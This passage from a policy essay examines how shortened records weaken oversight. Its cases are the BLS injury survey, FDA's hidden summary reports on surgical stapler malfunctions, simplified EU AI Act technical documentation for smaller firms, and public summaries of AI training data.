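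One small firm's log would also be of little use for spotting trends. In 2025 private employers recorded 2.3 cases per 100 full-time workers. At that rate a firm with eight full-time workers would have a recordable case about once in five years, so its log would be empty in most years. Combined logs from many small firms could be used to see whether injuries were rising in a particular trade, such as joinery.

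### A survey in place of universal logs

The Bureau of Labor Statistics gets that wider picture by surveying a sample of about 230,000 workplaces a year, grouped by state, industry and size, according to its handbook, *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*. The smallest size group covers workplaces with one to ten employees. Before the year begins, the Bureau writes to the employers it has chosen, and those that OSHA normally exempts must keep a log for that year.

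This recovers much of the national information at much lower cost. With 8.1 million workplaces to choose from, the average one would be selected about once in 35 years. Small ones are selected less often because, as the State of Oregon tells its employers, large employers have a greater chance of selection.

The survey can't replace the log as a warning about a particular workplace. The Bureau keeps the answers confidential and may not use them for regulation, so OSHA never sees them. If the Bureau surveyed the joinery with eight staff, the two cuts would count towards the national figures, but OSHA still wouldn't know about the saw. The survey also leaves out the smallest farms, which OSHA's severe injury reports don't cover either.

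The latest results, for 2025, show 2.4 million injuries and illnesses in private industry, 3 per cent fewer than in 2024 and the third yearly fall in a row. About half of the 2025 fall was in illnesses, mainly respiratory ones. Jon Gelman, a workers' compensation lawyer, asks whether the system behind these figures can still be trusted to record what is happening in workplaces (Gelman, 2026, *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters*).

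There were good reasons to doubt the count well before 2025. The Bureau hired a contractor to interview people at 1,852 workplaces that had answered the 2013 survey. *The Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses Respondent Follow-Up Survey* (Rogers, 2020) reports that only 43 per cent had kept the log, although the Bureau had notified all of them that they must. The figure was 41 per cent for small workplaces, 71 for medium-sized and 85 for large. Many workplaces had filled in the survey from insurance claims or their own files, which follow different definitions.

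The interviewers also described an employee who sprains an ankle on a Friday, takes the weekend off on a doctor's advice and returns on Monday. The employer should record this as an injury with two days away from work. Only 56 per cent of workplaces knew to record it at all, and more than half of those that did thought it involved no days away.

Inexperience is part of the problem. At 51 per cent of the workplaces, the person who completed the survey was doing it for the first time. Most small employers don't have to keep a log because only a sample of them is surveyed, but those selected have seldom kept one before.

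Requiring logs from every employer would not necessarily solve this. Between 2009 and 2012, OSHA checked the records of employers that already had to keep them and found violations at close to half of the sites. Workers told inspectors that the main causes of missing cases were fear of reprisals and company programs that disciplined injured workers. Studies comparing the survey with insurance claims consistently find that it misses cases, but their estimates of how many differ. If the missing share stays roughly constant, the trend is still useful even though the total is too low. But a change in how employers keep records could look like a change in safety.

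## Summary reports of medical device malfunctions

Medical device makers, like employers, must report certain injuries to a federal agency soon after learning of them. From 1997 to 2019, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let some makers send a much shorter record of these events. Eligibility depended on the type of device, not the size of the firm, and one of the biggest makers of surgical staplers used the shorter reports, so this example gives little idea of what small firms save. It is relevant here because incident reports are one of the four kinds of AI record that lawmakers and companies are now shortening.

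### One report for each event

A manufacturer must send FDA a separate report whenever it learns that one of its devices may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that harmed nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. It normally has 30 days to report, or five working days if it must act to prevent a serious risk to the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions, according to FDA's *Medical Devices and Device-Led Combination Products; Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program* (2018). If a device fails and the surgeon manages without it, only the manufacturer has to tell FDA.

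FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year. Since 1999 it has published them in MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a database that surgeons, researchers and hospital buyers search for patterns. A report can include the model and lot number, the patient's age, a written account of what happened, and the results of the manufacturer's investigation. FDA's *MDR Data Files* warns that the database can't show how often a device fails, because many failures go unreported and nobody records how many times the device is used.

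### Summary reports by exemption

FDA introduced the shorter record to save its own time. About 15 staff had to review the thousands of injury and malfunction reports that arrived each month. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official, recalled in KFF Health News' March 2019 investigation, *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, that many reports were so alike that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". FDA let manufacturers ask for an exemption and instead send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, which reviewers could scan for new problems or sudden increases.

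FDA called this alternative summary reporting. According to its 2019 announcement, *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, it granted 108 exemptions, each to one manufacturer for certain well-known problems with a particular device. Manufacturers still had to report nearly all deaths individually. Mulero (2019) wrote in *FDA Flags 41,000 Adverse Event Reports Linked to Surgical Staplers, Staples* that the exemption did not cover serious injuries, but the files FDA later released have a code for them.

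The spreadsheet had a line for each event, so FDA still had the separate cases. Each line gave the manufacturer, the brand and model, the date the manufacturer learned of the event, and codes for the type of problem. It left out the written account, the lot number and the findings of any investigation. For example, a line could show that a certain model of stapler had failed to form its staples, but not what tissue the surgeon was stapling or whether the staples were the right size for it. Without lot numbers, nobody could tell from the spreadsheet whether several failures came from one faulty batch.

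FDA did not put the spreadsheets in MAUDE, and later said their format was incompatible with the database. Kessler recalled that the programme covered only a few devices at first and that FDA published the list. He was surprised to learn in 2019 that the list was no longer public. Robert Califf, a former head of FDA, told KFF Health News that he had never heard of the programme.

### What surgeons could see about staplers

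A surgical stapler cuts tissue and seals the edges with staples, often in keyhole surgery. If it fails on a major blood vessel, the patient can bleed to death. The surgeon Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix when the stapler locked up. He searched MAUDE for similar cases and found "nothing". He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

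In 2016, FDA's public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while manufacturers sent FDA nearly 10,000 malfunction reports in spreadsheets that were not public. A surgeon who relied on the database would have concluded that staplers almost never failed. From 2011 to 2018, the spreadsheets contained more than 56,000 malfunctions, according to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*. The total for those years, including the public reports, was 109,997 events, which ECRI's *4 Ways to Prevent Harm from Surgical Staplers* breaks down into 412 deaths, 11,181 serious injuries and 98,404 malfunctions. The public therefore could not see about half of the events and 57 per cent of the malfunctions.

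However, comparing 84 reports with 10,000 exaggerates the effect of the exemption. MAUDE has separate codes for staplers and staples, and manufacturers had filed most of the public reports under staples, even when the stapler was probably at fault. FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2019) counted more than 41,000 public reports under the two codes between January 2011 and March 2018, or about 5,700 a year. Anyone who searched both codes would have found plenty of evidence of a problem, but still fewer than half of the malfunctions.

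The exemption also made it hard to compare brands. Medtronic, which owns the stapler maker Covidien, used it until July 2017. Ethicon, the other major maker, said it never had. If each company had 3,000 malfunctions in a year (an invented figure), Ethicon's would all be in MAUDE and Covidien's would be in a spreadsheet at FDA. A hospital comparing the public reports would have had reason to prefer Covidien, even though its staplers were no safer. Christine Posin, a consultant to device makers, told KFF Health News that sales representatives could show doctors only the public reports.

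The trend was misleading too. Medtronic's public reports of staple problems rose from about 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, after the exemption had ended. Most of that increase probably occurred because the company changed where it sent its reports.

KFF Health News described several patients who died or suffered severe injuries after staplers failed in surgery. The manufacturer disputed that its staplers were defective, and the lawsuits did not establish whether fuller public data would have changed what the surgeons did. The missing reports may therefore have harmed patients, but any such harm has not been measured.

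### What FDA knew

FDA staff had the summary report counts. In 2004 S. Lori Brown, then an FDA official, published an article in a surgical journal on stapler accidents. She called the 112 deaths publicly reported between 1994 and 2001 a "reason for concern". She also found that manufacturers had filed more than 5,100 summary reports in the first 28 months of their exemption, or about 2,200 a year. In 2016 they filed nearly 10,000. Some of the increase may reflect more operations with staplers, but the spreadsheets were supposed to help reviewers notice increases like this one.

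Yet FDA kept staplers in class I, its lowest-risk category, alongside tongue depressors and bandages. Since 1994, manufacturers had been able to sell new models without FDA review. The staples were in class II, which required a review.

So FDA knew the number of stapler failures, although it lacked the details of each case, and it left the rules as they were. Surgeons and hospital buyers did not have the counts, which might have led them to change their technique or buy a different brand. Outsiders, who had never seen the figures, could not ask why FDA was not acting on them.

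The day after KFF Health News published the figures, FDA wrote to health care providers, promising to analyse the summary reports and hold a public meeting, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Announces Sweeping Plan To Review Safety Of Surgical Staplers*. Within seven weeks it had proposed to move staplers for internal use into class II. The publicity probably sped up this work but did not start all of it. FDA had already been analysing the public reports, and it noted in its March announcement that it had issued earlier warnings about staplers.

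Keeping the reports secret also limited how FDA could use them. By law, the scientific evidence FDA relies on to reclassify a device must be public, so the agency could not use the spreadsheets to justify stricter rules for staplers without first publishing them.

### Whether the problems were already well known

The FDA defended the exemptions by saying they covered only familiar problems. Jeff Shuren, the head of its device centre, wrote that the labels often already described these risks, and that summary reports let staff concentrate on new and less understood ones.

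This is partly right. ECRI, a non-profit that studies the safety of medical technology, put staplers on its annual list of top ten hazards in 2010 and 2017, although none of its device experts knew about the summary reports. FDA reviewed 30 clinical studies and found much the same malfunctions as in the public reports. In the median study, malfunctions affected 1.8 per cent of patients, and about three-quarters of the malfunctions had no major consequences.

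But a surgeon who knows that staplers sometimes jam doesn't necessarily know how often they do, which models are worst or whether the problem is growing. The existing labels also didn't deal with the risks well enough. In May 2019 FDA's expert panel unanimously recommended moving internal staplers into class II, and FDA did so in October 2021. FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) requires manufacturers to test their staplers' performance, test whether surgeons can use them correctly from the instructions, and add warnings, such as one against using them on the aorta.

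The reclassification shows that a familiar hazard can still need stricter rules, but it does not prove that the spreadsheets contained an unknown one. FDA made its case in the 2019 proposal from public reports, recalls and published studies, and the law lets it treat a reevaluation of old data as "new information". Because the hazard was familiar, FDA had a reason to spare its staff thousands of similar narratives, but only a weak reason to keep the number of failures from surgeons.

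### The end of the programme

In 2017 FDA revoked most of the exemptions and required manufacturers that kept theirs to file a public "companion report" in MAUDE with the total number of events in each quarter. Staplers lost their eligibility in February 2019. *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting for Devices* (Brennan, 2019) reported that FDA announced in May that it would end the programme, in a notice that also concerned breast implants. In June FDA revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions, which covered dental implants, implantable defibrillators and pacemaker electrodes.

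FDA also released the spreadsheets from 1999 to 2019, which made more than six million records public but did not fully restore the lost information. Lenz (2019), in *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency*, noted that the data came only as compressed files, one for each year. FDA has not added them to MAUDE, so a surgeon who searches there for stapler failures in 2016 won't find the ones recorded in these files. A researcher who combines the files with MAUDE has to avoid counting events from the companion reports twice. The spreadsheets never included lot numbers or written accounts, so FDA could not release them.

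### The new summary reports

FDA had already started a replacement, the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program, in August 2018. Manufacturers of eligible devices can group similar malfunctions into one report each quarter without asking permission. In 2019, more than 5,600 device types were eligible, including mechanical heart valves.

| | Ordinary report | Old summary line | New summary report |
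|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | One event | One event | Malfunctions with the same brand, model and problem codes |
| Written account | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lot or serial numbers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Results of investigation | Yes | No | Yes, summarised |
| Deadline | Usually 30 days | Quarterly to yearly | A month after each quarter ends |
| Public when filed | Yes | No | Yes |

Each new report must begin with the number of malfunctions it covers. This avoids a problem that KFF Health News found with another FDA exemption, which let makers of pelvic mesh file one injury report with an attached spreadsheet of up to 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits. Anyone counting reports in MAUDE would have counted those as one injury.

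Manufacturers must still report every death and serious injury individually. They must also go back to individual reports for malfunctions in any of these situations:

- The fault needs urgent action to protect the public.
- The manufacturer is recalling the device because of a health risk.
- FDA wants individual reports to investigate a public health issue.
- FDA has barred the manufacturer from the programme, for example for breaking its rules.
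- The malfunction is of a type that the manufacturer has not reported for that device before. Only the first case needs an individual report.

New types of device usually become eligible for summary reporting only after two years, because FDA considers detailed and timely information important during that period.

Some manufacturers asked FDA to simplify reports further by grouping malfunctions by product family. FDA refused because a family can contain devices that work differently and fail for different reasons. It also refused other manufacturers' requests to replace the detailed account with a brief overview, but agreed to drop individual reports for the least serious recalls. Patients and other commenters worried that the public would learn less, and FDA answered that the written account and the malfunction count would prevent this.

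Summary reporting saves time by reducing the number of reports manufacturers file, rather than by leaving out information. FDA estimated that submitting a summary takes about six minutes, the same as an individual report, although one commenter thought this estimate was far too low. At that rate, a manufacturer with 100 identical malfunctions in a quarter would spend six minutes on submission instead of ten hours. It must still investigate the malfunctions and keep its own files.

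Summary reports still delay or omit some information. A manufacturer that learns of a malfunction on 1 January can wait until 30 April to report it, instead of reporting within 30 days. The required items don't include the date of each malfunction, so a reader may not be able to tell whether ten failures were spread over the quarter or happened in one week. Patients' ages and weights are optional. The rule on new types of malfunction depends on the manufacturer recognising that a fault is new, and a manufacturer that files a new fault under a familiar code could leave it in the summary total.

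### How well the new reports work

FDA piloted the summary format before adopting it and expected it to be as effective as individual reports. It regularly reviews which devices are eligible, according to its *Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program*. In 2024 it published guidance with sample reports for manufacturers to follow (Al-Faruque, 2024, *FDA finalizes malfunction reporting requirement guidance for lower-risk devices to ease burdens*). As of 2026, there seems to be no published evaluation of whether the summaries have helped anyone find hazards sooner or caused anyone to miss them.

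The closest evidence covers MAUDE as a whole. A study published in the BMJ in March 2025 reviewed about 4.4 million reports and found that manufacturers often filed late, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). Among reports with usable dates, 22.4 per cent of those on high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 per cent of those on low-risk devices, according to BMJ Group. The researchers could not tell why manufacturers were late or whether the delays harmed patients. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines whether MAUDE can capture faults specific to devices that use AI. This is a separate issue from FDA's public summaries of those devices.

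FDA's *Product Classification* lists staplers as "Ineligible" for the new summary reports, so manufacturers have to report each malfunction individually. MAUDE now has much fuller information about staplers. The stapler problems most often reported there since 2021 are failure to fire and failure to form staples, according to FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle*.

The yearly counts are still hard to interpret. MAUDE received 109 reports under the stapler code in 2023, 1,126 in 2024 and 1,082 in 2025. FDA gives no reason for the tenfold jump. Staplers may have failed more often, or manufacturers may have begun to use the stapler code for problems they had previously filed under staples.

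## The European Union's simplified technical documentation for smaller AI companies

The American agencies mostly shortened reports that companies had been filing for years, so auditors could compare the short form with the full one. The European Union has decided to shorten the technical documentation of AI systems before any company has had to produce it. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and the European Commission, the Union's executive, does not seem to have published the short form. Judgements about what the form might leave out therefore have to be based on the wording of the law and on what happened in similar cases.

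### The full file and the short form

The AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets no requirements for most systems. While preparing the law, the European Commission estimated that 85 per cent of systems would fall into this last group, according to answers it publishes for businesses. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of a sensitive use, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or assessing people for loans. Others are safety components of products that the Union already regulates, such as the AI in a surgical robot. These examples come from the Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*.

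Article 11 of the AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give officials enough information to check. It must contain at least the items in Annex IV, "as applicable to the relevant AI system", so a simple system already needs a shorter file than a complicated one. The provider must keep the file up to date and retain it for ten years after the system goes on sale.

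The 2024 AI Act let small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which have fewer than 250 staff, provide the technical documentation listed in Annex IV "in a simplified manner". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, extended this to small mid-caps (SMCs). *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), by the technology trade association ACT, defines SMCs as companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover below €150 million. The Commission estimated that giving SMCs the same benefits as SMEs would ease the rules for 8,250 more companies.

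A smaller company that chooses to simplify its technical documentation must use the Commission's form. Notified bodies, the outside assessors that governments designate, have to accept the form, but they can still ask for more evidence or tests before they approve a system.

"In a simplified manner" could mean the same facts in fewer words, or fewer facts. The Act still requires every Annex IV item and a file "clear and comprehensive" enough for officials to assess the system, which favours the first reading. In practice, the form will probably determine which facts companies report, because they will fill in the boxes it contains.

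### No form yet, and no duty until 2027

The Commission has been responsible for designing a simplified form for SMEs since August 2024. *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, a Portuguese government list of the documents that support the Act, does not include one. The Commission has been working on other guidance. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists planned guidance on simplified quality management and on monitoring AI systems after sale, and *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* concerns a document that some users of high-risk systems must write. These sources are only weak evidence that the SME form is not being drafted, since officials may be working on it without having announced it.

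The European Union postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for sensitive uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. A recruitment tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore have no technical file for years, whereas one first sold two months later would need one immediately. The exemption applies to companies of any size, and an authority would lose far more information from it than from a short answer on a form.

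### Annex IV, heading by heading

The European Commission's *Annex IV* has nine headings. The table is an inference from these headings, since nobody outside the Commission knows what questions the form will include. It assumes that a provider answers each heading briefly but honestly.

| Heading | A short answer would keep | It could lose | Kind of loss | Recoverable on request? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
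| 1. General description | Purpose, provider, version | Component versions, links to other software | Dropped field | Mostly, from the product and its instructions |
| 2. Design, data and testing | Model used, data sources, main test score | Reasons for design choices, labelling methods, signed test reports | Summary in place of records | Reports if the provider kept them, reasons often not |
| 3. Performance, limits and human oversight | Overall accuracy, main limits | Accuracy for particular groups, foreseeable side effects | Summary in place of records | By retesting, if that version still runs |
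| 4. Suitability of the performance measures | Name of each measure | Why the provider chose it | Dropped field | Yes, an expert can judge it afresh |
| 5. Risk management | Main risks and safeguards | Risks that the provider considered and dismissed | Summary in place of records | Only from dated working papers |
| 6. Changes over the system's life | Major releases | Small updates | Summary in place of records | Usually, from the software's change history |
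| 7. Standards applied | List of standards | How the provider met requirements that no standard covers | Unchecked statement | Partly, by questioning and testing |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | Everything | Nothing | None | Not needed |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | Who collects complaints | What would trigger a repair | Dropped field | The plan, but not data that nobody collected |

The test results under headings 2 and 3 are probably the most serious loss. Suppose a company tests its CV sorter on 2,000 past applications and finds that it agrees with expert recruiters 90 per cent of the time. Agreement is 93 per cent for the 1,600 applicants under fifty and 78 per cent for the 400 who are older. A short answer of "90 per cent" would be true but would leave out the difference between age groups. An authority could ask for the full test report, but the short answer would give it no reason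 to.

The full documentation can also lead companies to take measurements they might otherwise skip. A provider that must report accuracy for each group has to measure it. If the form requires only an overall score, a busy team might never break down the results by age, and an authority that requested those figures two years later would find that they didn't exist.

Timing matters most for heading 5, because an explanation that a company writes after an accident is much less useful than a note it wrote before the sale. The ten-year rule covers the file itself, so a company that condenses twenty pages of risk analysis into one may not have to keep the original twenty.

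The late standards could make a short form riskier under heading 7. A provider that has followed official standards can list them. Where no standards exist, Annex IV instead asks for a detailed description of how the provider met the Act's requirements. If the form shortened that description too, nobody outside the company would have a detailed account of what it did.

The 2026 regulation made heading 9 less uniform for providers of every size. Instead of imposing a single template for monitoring plans, as it had planned, the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers wanted companies to be able to fit the plan to their own organisation, but authorities may find it harder to compare different companies' plans.

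Headings 1, 4 and 8 are much safer to shorten, at least for a system that a company built entirely itself. The form's quality will therefore probably depend less on its length than on what the Commission cuts. Before American bank regulators created their short form for quarterly accounts, they questioned the staff who used each item. The Commission could ask similar questions of market surveillance authorities, the national regulators who will police AI systems.

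### Who reads the file

For most sensitive uses, the provider checks its own system against the Act, signs a declaration and starts selling. The main exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where the provider may need an outside assessor, called a notified body. Many regulated products also go through an outside assessment under their own safety laws, although some manufacturers can avoid it by following official standards. Assessors must accept the short form, but this makes no difference to a company selling a CV sorter or a credit scoring tool, because it has no assessor.

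Outsiders will usually read such a file only if an authority asks for it. Until then, the provider's claim that the system complies is unchecked, much like a small public company's claim that its financial controls work. An authority that asks for the file can also get access to the provider's training and testing data. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can see documents too. Under the 2026 changes, they request them from the market surveillance authority, which must, if necessary, get them from the provider without undue delay. These bodies also keep any power under other laws to ask the company directly.

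An authority can use these powers to obtain the detail missing from most short answers, but only if it has the staff and a reason to ask. In November 2026, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The reform also reduces the possible fines for SMCs. The largest fine for breaking most provider duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For SMEs, and now for SMCs as well, the limit is the lower of the two. An SMC with a turnover of €140 million would face at most €4.2 million instead of €15 million. The lower limit protects growing companies from ruinous fines, but it also weakens one of the few incentives to write an honest file when nobody may ever read it.

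*Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, by the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), describes a hypothetical forklift truck whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake. The driver has no record that would show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani mainly object to another part of the 2026 regulation, which took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements, including for technical documentation, into the separate machinery law by August 2028. Lawmakers chose that date to avoid a legal gap, and other products have the same deadline, so machinery will lose documentation only if the Commission is late or writes weaker rules.

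### Lighter quality management

The Act also requires a provider to have a quality management system, with written procedures for designing and testing the system, managing data, keeping records and dealing with problems after sale. The 2024 Act let only microenterprises, the smallest companies, simplify parts of this quality management system. The 2026 regulation extends the option to all SMEs without partner or linked companies, according to the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission has to write guidelines on which parts these companies may simplify.

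Small mid-cap companies (SMCs) cannot use the simplified technical documentation, although the Commission's list of planned guidance mentions them alongside small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). They do benefit from a more general rule that a provider's quality management should be proportionate to its size, but every provider must still keep the "degree of rigour" needed to comply with the Act.

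Simplified technical documentation and simplified quality management may do more harm together than separately. An authority can fill the gaps in a short file if the company has good internal records, which the quality system requires it to keep. Suppose a ten-person firm writes on the form that it tested for bias and found no significant difference. Under full quality procedures, there should be a dated test report, but under lighter ones the evidence may be a spreadsheet on a former engineer's laptop. If the Commission allows short answers about testing, it would be wise to exclude record-keeping from the parts of quality management that SMEs may simplify.

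### The register entry for systems judged not high-risk

A system with a sensitive use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it meets one of a few conditions, such as doing only a narrow procedural task or preparing material for a human decision. A program that copies names and dates from CVs into a table might qualify. The provider decides this itself, and must then enter the system in an EU database that the public can search.

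The Commission first proposed dropping these systems from the database. The European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Data Protection Board, which represents national privacy regulators, objected in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. They thought dropping the systems would weaken accountability and tempt providers to claim the exemption wrongly. The final law keeps the database entry but shortens it.

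The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VIII* shows the deleted items beside the new text. Point 7 briefly summarized the reasons for judging the system not high-risk, and point 9 listed the EU countries where it was available. An entry still gives the provider's name and contact details, the system's name and purpose, the condition the provider relies on to classify it as not high-risk, and whether it is on the market. The provider must keep these details up to date, which American law did not require of small hazardous waste producers for decades.

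Losing the list of countries may not matter much, since many providers sell software across the whole Union, but a Finnish official who wants to know which exempt recruitment tools are sold in Finland will have to ask the providers.

The summary of reasons is a greater loss, because only that part of the entry let readers judge the claim. Small mortgage lenders in the United States could likewise leave out the field that regulators needed to check their exemption. If 400 providers registered recruitment tools as doing only preparatory work, an official with the summaries could read all 400 in a few days and pick out the twenty with the weakest reasons. Without the summaries, the official must request assessments one at a time, choosing which to request based on little more than a name and a stated purpose.

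The European Union responds that providers must still write down their assessment before a system goes on sale, and that national authorities can request it. Lawmakers also argued that these systems pose no significant risk, and that registering them remains "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". This is a fair response for authorities, since the information still exists. It does not help a rejected job applicant, a journalist or a researcher, who could have read the summary in the database but have no similar right to see the assessment. Leaving out the summary also saves providers little work, because they could copy a few sentences from the assessment they have already written.

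### Whether company size predicts the hazard

The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, then lets smaller companies document it in less detail. This is better than exempting small companies outright, because a small company's credit scoring tool still has to meet the same requirements as a large bank's. But the amount of documentation the law requires for two equally dangerous systems depends on the size of the companies that sell them.

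Lawmakers justified including SMCs by the burden of compliance, not by lower risk. They noted that SMCs grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but face similar paperwork, and that a company should not face the full rules for large enterprises as soon as it outgrows the SME limit. Industry groups had made the same case. ACT said its members found the high-risk duties disproportionate for small companies. KIBV (2026), the German AI association, argued that companies just past the SME limit have the same trouble with compliance and raising money. Compliance does have a fixed cost, but extending the relief only moves the sudden increase in duties from 250 employees to 750.

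A rule based on staff numbers can also give the lighter duty to the company whose system affects more people. Suppose a company with 15 employees builds a CV sorter on another company's language model, and 300 employers use it to screen two million applicants a year. A bank with 20,000 staff builds its own sorter and screens 50,000. Only the small company may use the short form, but if each sorter wrongly rejects one applicant in a hundred, the small company's errors affect 20,000 people and the bank's affect 500.

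A test based on the number of people affected would reflect the potential harm better than one based on company size. A new company could not know that number in advance, but it could start with the short form and complete the full file once its system had assessed, say, 100,000 people.

The businesses using a small company's system offer some protection in the meantime, because the short form does not shorten the instructions the company must give them. Those instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known limits and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups, so an authority could find some of the missing figures there. There is no evidence yet on whether small providers' high-risk systems cause more or less harm than those of large ones.

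### What a small company can get from its supplier

Annex IV requires the provider to describe how it used or modified "pre-trained systems or tools" from third parties. A company that builds on someone else's model may not know enough to do this fully. It can describe its own changes, but it did not choose the model's training data or run the developer's tests.

*The AI Act questions you can now ask your supplier* (Heaton, 2026) points out to small firms that developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, must document certain information and give it to authorities or to companies that build on the models. This duty has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The duty does not cover models under a free and open licence, except those powerful enough for the Act to class them as a "systemic risk". A small company that downloads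 an open model may therefore have only what the developer chose to publish.

A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general chatbot to score job interviews, becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The 2026 regulation specifies that the original provider must give the company enough technical documentation to assess compliance, a warning of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also adds fines for suppliers that refuse. The known failure modes may be the most useful part for a small company, which could not afford to find them all itself.

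However, a supplier does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough. A small company that ignored the prohibition would have no right to the supplier's documents when writing its technical documentation, and would have to guess when describing the underlying system.

If a supplier intends its model or tool for a high-risk system, it and the company building that system must agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will provide. The law exempts suppliers of free open-source tools from this requirement, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A company with 15 staff is unlikely to get much more than the standard contract offers from a developer with millions of customers.

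The supplier may also update the model after the small company has finished its tests. Heading 1 of Annex IV requires the versions of relevant software, and investigators would need these to work out which version of the model made a harmful decision. If the short form requires only the model's name, the small company may have no reason to record the version. Even the full file may not capture a supplier's update, because heading 6 covers changes made by the provider and does not mention changes by its suppliers.

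## Summaries of training data

A small company that builds on another developer's model relies on that developer to disclose what the model was trained on. Two laws now require developers to publish at least a summary of this data. The EU AI Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model, including those that give their models away, and California's AB 2013, the Training Data Transparency Act, covers developers of generative AI. Both laws mainly serve authors, artists and people whose personal data may have been used in training. Safety researchers can use the summaries too, but the summaries leave out much of the information they need.

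### What a full record would hold

Language models learn from tokens, pieces of text about three-quarters of a word long on average. The largest models now learn from more than ten trillion tokens. A full record would list every source of that text and describe how the developer collected, filtered and combined it.

| Item | Safety question it helps to answer | Commission's template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
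| Sources | Could somebody have planted material there? | Large public datasets and top web domains | Sources or owners, in outline |
| Collection dates | Was a test already online when the developer gathered the data? | Latest date, and the period of any web crawling | Collection period |
| Licences | Could an outsider get the same data and check it? | Whether the developer has licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
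| Filtering | Did the developer remove hazardous or illegal material? | Illegal material only | Any cleaning, and its purpose |
| Mixing proportions | How strongly did one source shape the model? | Not required | Not required |
| Synthetic data | Could another model have passed on its faults? | Names of the models used, if on the market | Whether the developer used any |

Data collection dates matter most for interpreting test results. If researchers put a chemistry exam for AI models online in March and a developer collected web pages until June, the model may have trained on the answers, in which case a high score shows memory rather than skill. Readers can tell from the dates that this could have happened, but only a search of the data for the exam questions can confirm whether it did.

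Proportions matter because developers can train a model several times on material they consider good. A source that makes up 1 per cent of the collected text could make up 10 per cent of the training text once repeats are counted. If that source turns out to contain false medical advice, the 10 per cent figure is the better guide to the damage.

### The Commission's template

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form providers must use for the summary, which covers every stage of training. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to publish the summary by the time a new model goes on the market. They have until August 2027 for older models.

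A provider must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type, such as text or images. It can describe smaller datasets together. If the provider gathered web pages with its own crawler (a program that collects pages automatically), it must list the top 10 per cent of domains (website names such as example.com), ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized enterprises need to list only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

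The cap of 1,000 domains applies to any SME that crawls more than 20,000, and in a large crawl it leaves out the sources of most pages. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, draws on 4 million domains. The top 1,000 hold 13 per cent of its pages and the top 10,000 hold 28 per cent, according to *EU Training Data Transparency*, a proposal by Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. For a crawl of that size, a large company would have to list 400,000 domains, while an SME could list 1,000 and leave the sources of about 87 per cent of the pages unnamed.

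Listing only its top 1,000 domains saves the SME very little work, because it still has to rank all its domains to find them. American factories likewise had to calculate their waste before they knew whether they could use the short form. Exporting a longer list takes a few more seconds, and the template lets providers supply the list as a downloadable file.

The rule is unclear even for large companies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that developers did not know whether to count the 10 per cent separately for text, images and other types of content or for all content together.

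The template also replaces exact sizes with three broad bands: for text, less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The blogger Maynard, who compares the published summaries, found GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a small open model with 3 billion parameters in the same top band. Open Future, a European group that campaigns for openness online, had proposed exact figures for size and composition, and criticised the change in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*.

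### What developers wrote in it

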